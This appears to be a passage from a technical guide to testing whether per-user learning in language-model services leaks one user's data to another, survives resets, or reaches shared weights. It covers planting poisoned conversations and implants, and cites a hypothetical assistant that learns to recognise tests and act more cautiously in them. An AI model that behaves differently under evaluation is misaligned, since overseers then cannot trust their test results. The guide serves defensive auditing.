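B's session should use the same prescribed replies in every run. If the model chose its own words, one different token would change everything after it, and the later probabilities would not be comparable. One prescribed reply should name Copper Lantern, because probabilities can reveal a leak that B's ordinary answers would not. If A's writes raise the probability of that name from one in a billion to one in a million, B will almost never see the name, but its log-probability rises by 6.9.

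B's probabilities vary slightly even if nothing leaks, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The GPU adds numbers in an order that suits the batch size, so B's result depends on how many other requests the server is handling. According to *LLM-42* (2026), these small differences spread through the layers and from token to token until the model outputs a different word.

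In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies, even though it always took the most likely token. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With GPU programs that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, these programs took 42 seconds, compared with the normal 26.

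Serving software such as SGLang now offers a deterministic mode based on this work, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. The mode makes small leaks easier to see. It is slower, but that matters little in a test. The reviewer should also test the normal configuration, since it runs different GPU programs and may have different faults.

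In the normal configuration, the reviewer needs a tolerance. For each run in step 2, the reviewer notes the largest change in any token's log-probability and finds the value that 99% of these runs stay below. If that value is 0.02, about two out of 200 runs in step 3 should exceed it by chance. Ten out of 200 would be strong evidence of a leak, because chance alone would produce that many in fewer than one test in 10,000.

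Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, set thresholds in a similar way to detect when a provider runs a language model incorrectly. They used honest runs to define normal variation and accepted a false alarm rate of 1%. When they pooled honest runs from different kinds of GPU, the range of normal variation for one model was so wide that their standard method missed the smallest faults. The method detected those faults when both sides used the same hardware and software. Variation also depends on the number format. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), probabilities varied several times as much in BF16 as in FP16, both common 16-bit formats. A reviewer should therefore set a separate tolerance for each combination of hardware, software and number format.

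A stricter version of the test needs no tolerance for numerical differences. The reviewer runs it twice, keeping B in the same position in a batch of the same size and having A's session write at the same moments. A's session writes from neutral text in one run and from marker texts of equal length in the other. The order of additions depends on the shape of the batch, not on what A wrote, so in most models B's probabilities should match to the last digit across the two runs.

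Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, can be an exception. Karvonen and colleagues note that when these subnetworks have limited capacity, other users' tokens can affect which subnetworks process B's tokens. This effect happens without a write and ends with the batch, but it makes one user's output depend on another's input, as batch normalization does in the image classifiers. The reviewer should measure it separately, by varying A's text with all writes off, so that the tolerance does not hide it.

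### Test 2: the reset and the return of the history

The reviewer teaches A's session the marker, resets A's state and then checks the weights and the behavior. After a full reset, every number in the fast weights or adapter, the optimizer state and the buffers should exactly equal its value in the trusted version, because copying involves no rounding. The reviewer should read these values from the memory the GPU uses, not from the file on disk. In a new session, the probability of "Copper Lantern" should also be back within its range from before the marker was taught.

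Each check can find a fault that the other misses. If the weights match but the town's name still appears in the session's output, the marker probably remained in a cache, a saved note or a second copy of the weights. If the weights differ but the marker is gone, the reset was incomplete, and a different implant might have persisted.

Rereading stored text can repeat the original write, so the reviewer should next let the service rebuild A's adapter from the user's history and ask about the river again. The history must not be in the context window when the reviewer asks, or the model could copy the answer from it. If the marker is back, the reset worked but the rebuilding process let the planted text through. The reviewer can then delete the text with the provider's usual cleanup tools and rebuild the adapter once more. If the marker returns again, a copy probably remains in a summary, draft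 or note.

The test should also include markers planted long before the reset. If the provider keeps snapshots for 16 days, the reviewer can plant markers 1, 9 and 20 days before the reset and check whether staff choose a snapshot that predates each one. For the 20-day-old marker, staff should notice that no snapshot is old enough and return to the base weights.

### Test 3: every route into shared weights

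Promotion, in which one user's information reaches weights that other users share, can happen when a provider merges or averages adapters, retrains the shared model on conversations or ratings, or trains a hypernetwork or a bank of common adapter parts. The reviewer plants details about a different invented river for each process, runs all the processes in a test copy of the service, and asks about every river from a new account. If the answers include the details planted about a river, the matching process has promoted them.

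A single conversation may be too weak to change a model's answers even if it is used in training. The reviewer should plant several hundred, since about 250 poisoned documents were enough in the pretraining experiments. The reviewer should also search the training data for the rivers' names. Finding one there proves that private text entered the training process, whatever the model answers when asked from the new account. Conversations from customers who have opted out of training should mention a different river, whose name should never appear in the data.

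If the provider deliberately promotes lessons, the reviewer can test its promotion rules with the same method. If a rule requires several independent users, a marker planted from one account should not be promoted. The reviewer can also plant one marker from 20 new accounts and another from 20 established accounts that all read the same document. If either marker is promoted, the provider is counting accounts without checking whether they are independent.

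### Test 4: forced failures

Servers are most likely to mix up two users under conditions that ordinary traffic rarely produces, so the reviewer has to create those conditions. Each test account should have its own marker, so that a wrong answer shows which account's state the session read.

| Failure | How to force it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Crash during a write | Stop the server after it computes new fast weights but before it commits them | The session continues from the last committed version |
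| Resumed session | Reopen A's session on a machine that has just served B | The session knows A's marker and not B's |
| Swapped adapter | Change the routing table so that A's entry leads to B's adapter | The server rejects the adapter and uses the shared model alone |
| Wrong speculative branch | Have the server work ahead on a guess that contains a new marker, then reject the guess | The session has not learned the new marker |

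Researchers injected five owner and version failures into *RW-TTT*, which sets a useful precedent. They required the batched system's loss to stay within a calibrated tolerance, but did not require its tokens to match exactly those produced by serving one session at a time. In a check with four combinations of adapter and subject area, the loss changed by less than 0.0034. A reviewer should repeat each failure at many moments, because a crash one millisecond later may expose a different fault.

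### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that a fraction p of trials leak and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the general form of this rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it to bound the rate of side effects that did not occur in a trial. *R-BED* calculates that 29 clean trials support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10, 299 support 1 in 100, and 2,995 support 1 in 1,000. A claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean trials.

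A report should give this bound as well as the number of leaks. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reported an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate when none of 20 components in a control test produced a false positive. Even a low bound can allow many leaks. In the hypothetical service with 10 million sessions a month, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 1,000 leaks a month. Ruling out more than one a month would take about 30 million trials without a leak.

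Forcing a fault takes far fewer trials than waiting for one. Suppose one write in a million crashes and half of these crashes leak. A reviewer who only watched ordinary traffic would need about 6 million writes to have a 95% chance of seeing a leak. With ten forced crashes, the chance of missing the leak is 1 in 1,024. Kaur's calculations show the same advantage for tests that sharply separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose one trial finds a problem in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, while on a benchmark unsafe models fail once in 1,000 prompts and safe ones half as often. One clean result from the trial is then about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts from the benchmark.

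The formula also requires the reviewer to count only independent trials. Thirty sessions in the same batch may either all leak or all stay clean. If they do, 1,000 such batches contain 30,000 sessions but only 1,000 independent trials, so the bound is 0.3% instead of 0.01%. Tokens within one reply are not independent trials either.

An attacker violates the independence assumption even more, because they choose when and how to trigger a fault. If canceling a request at one particular moment leaks another user's state, 30,000 random trials may never hit that moment, while an attacker who finds it can use it every time. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that clean trials cannot rule out an adversary who behaves normally until a system passes its tests and then attacks. The 3/n bound therefore applies only to accidental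 faults under conditions like those in the test. To guard against deliberate attacks, the provider needs the noninterference proof, a review of the code that the proof's assumptions depend on, and continued monitoring after release.

### Testing one model and running many

Even if isolation passes every test, a provider with a million private adapters runs a million slightly different models, and its safety tests before release covered only their shared starting model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that such tests stop being valid once a model learns in use. Safety institutes test a fixed model, assuming that users will get the same one. In the post's hypothetical example, a coding assistant passes its tests and then learns from users for six months. It picks up hacking techniques from security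 researchers, and it refuses less often because most people who object to a refusal turn out to have a legitimate purpose. It may also learn to recognize tests and behave more cautiously in them. The original results then no longer describe the model in use, even though no one has attacked it.

The post is about a single model that changes for everyone. Isolation prevents that kind of drift, and every full reset returns a user to the tested model. But isolation also means that no single retest covers all users. The post proposes separating the stable parts of a model from the parts that learn, and freezing the shared weights is one way to do this. Freezing them does not fully protect safety training, since temporary updates have weakened refusals in experiments.

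The provider can test a random sample of adapters from users who consent. If 300 pass, the 3/n rule puts the share that would fail below 1%, which could still be nearly 10,000 users out of a million. The result also applies only to users like those who consented, and attackers are unlikely to consent. If 100 of the million adapters contain an implant, a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including one. Sampling is therefore much better for measuring common drift, such as weaker refusals, than for finding rare poisoning. The provider can also create artificial users with deliberately difficult histories and inspect their adapters without reading anyone's private data.

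According to the Oxford post, a model that learns from its tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Isolated state makes this easier to avoid. The provider can copy a user's adapter, test the copy with writes switched off, and then delete the copy, so the original adapter never learns from the test.

Another option is to limit how far each adapter may move from the tested model. Comparing weights is easy, but a small change in weights can cause a large change in behavior. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, compared outputs instead. For each prompt in a fixed reference set, they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the adapted model's probabilities p for the next token and the base model's probabilities q:

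KL = sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens

The divergence is zero if the adapter changes nothing, and about 0.37 if the base gives two tokens 50% each and the adapter changes this to 90% and 10%.

Paula and colleagues trained three models of about a billion parameters on three tasks in a row, using one LoRA per model and two task orders. Across both orders, larger divergence was associated with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68). The correlation was −0.85 in one order but only −0.29, and not statistically significant, in the other. Training on the last task raised the Qwen model's divergence from 0.37 to 3.27, yet its average accuracy fell only from 61.0% to 59.1%. The researchers therefore do not consider the measure ready for setting automatic limits. A backdoor would also barely change the divergence unless the reference set contained the trigger. A provider can use a large divergence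 to decide which adapters to test first, but adapters with a small divergence still need testing.

The provider should also retest after a set number of writes as well as a set number of days, because a heavy user's adapter can change more in a week than a light user's does in a year. Regular resets make this easier. If no adapter lasts longer than ten days and the service does not rebuild it from old history, testers can simulate ten days of intensive use instead of predicting the effects of six months. The Oxford post also suggests looking inside the model after each update for the mechanisms that produce refusals. This check could take little enough compute to run on every adapter, but the post acknowledges that researchers do not yet have mature methods for following such mechanisms while a model learns.

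### Measurements to report

| Measurement | What to report |
|---|---|
| Marker strength | How often A's own session, and B's session with isolation switched off, gave the marker |
| Leaks between users | Number of leaks, number of independent trials and the 95% upper bound |
| Numerical tolerance | The limit, its false alarm rate, and the hardware, software and number format |
| Reset | Differences from the trusted state, and the marker's probability before the reset, after it and after rereading |
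| Promotion | For each route, how many marker conversations went in and whether a new account learned the marker |
| Forced failures | Number of attempts and wrong-user results for each kind of failure |
| Users' adapters | Number tested, share of invited users who consented, share that failed safety tests and largest divergence from the base |
| Validity | Versions tested, date of the tests, and the number of writes or days before the next ones |
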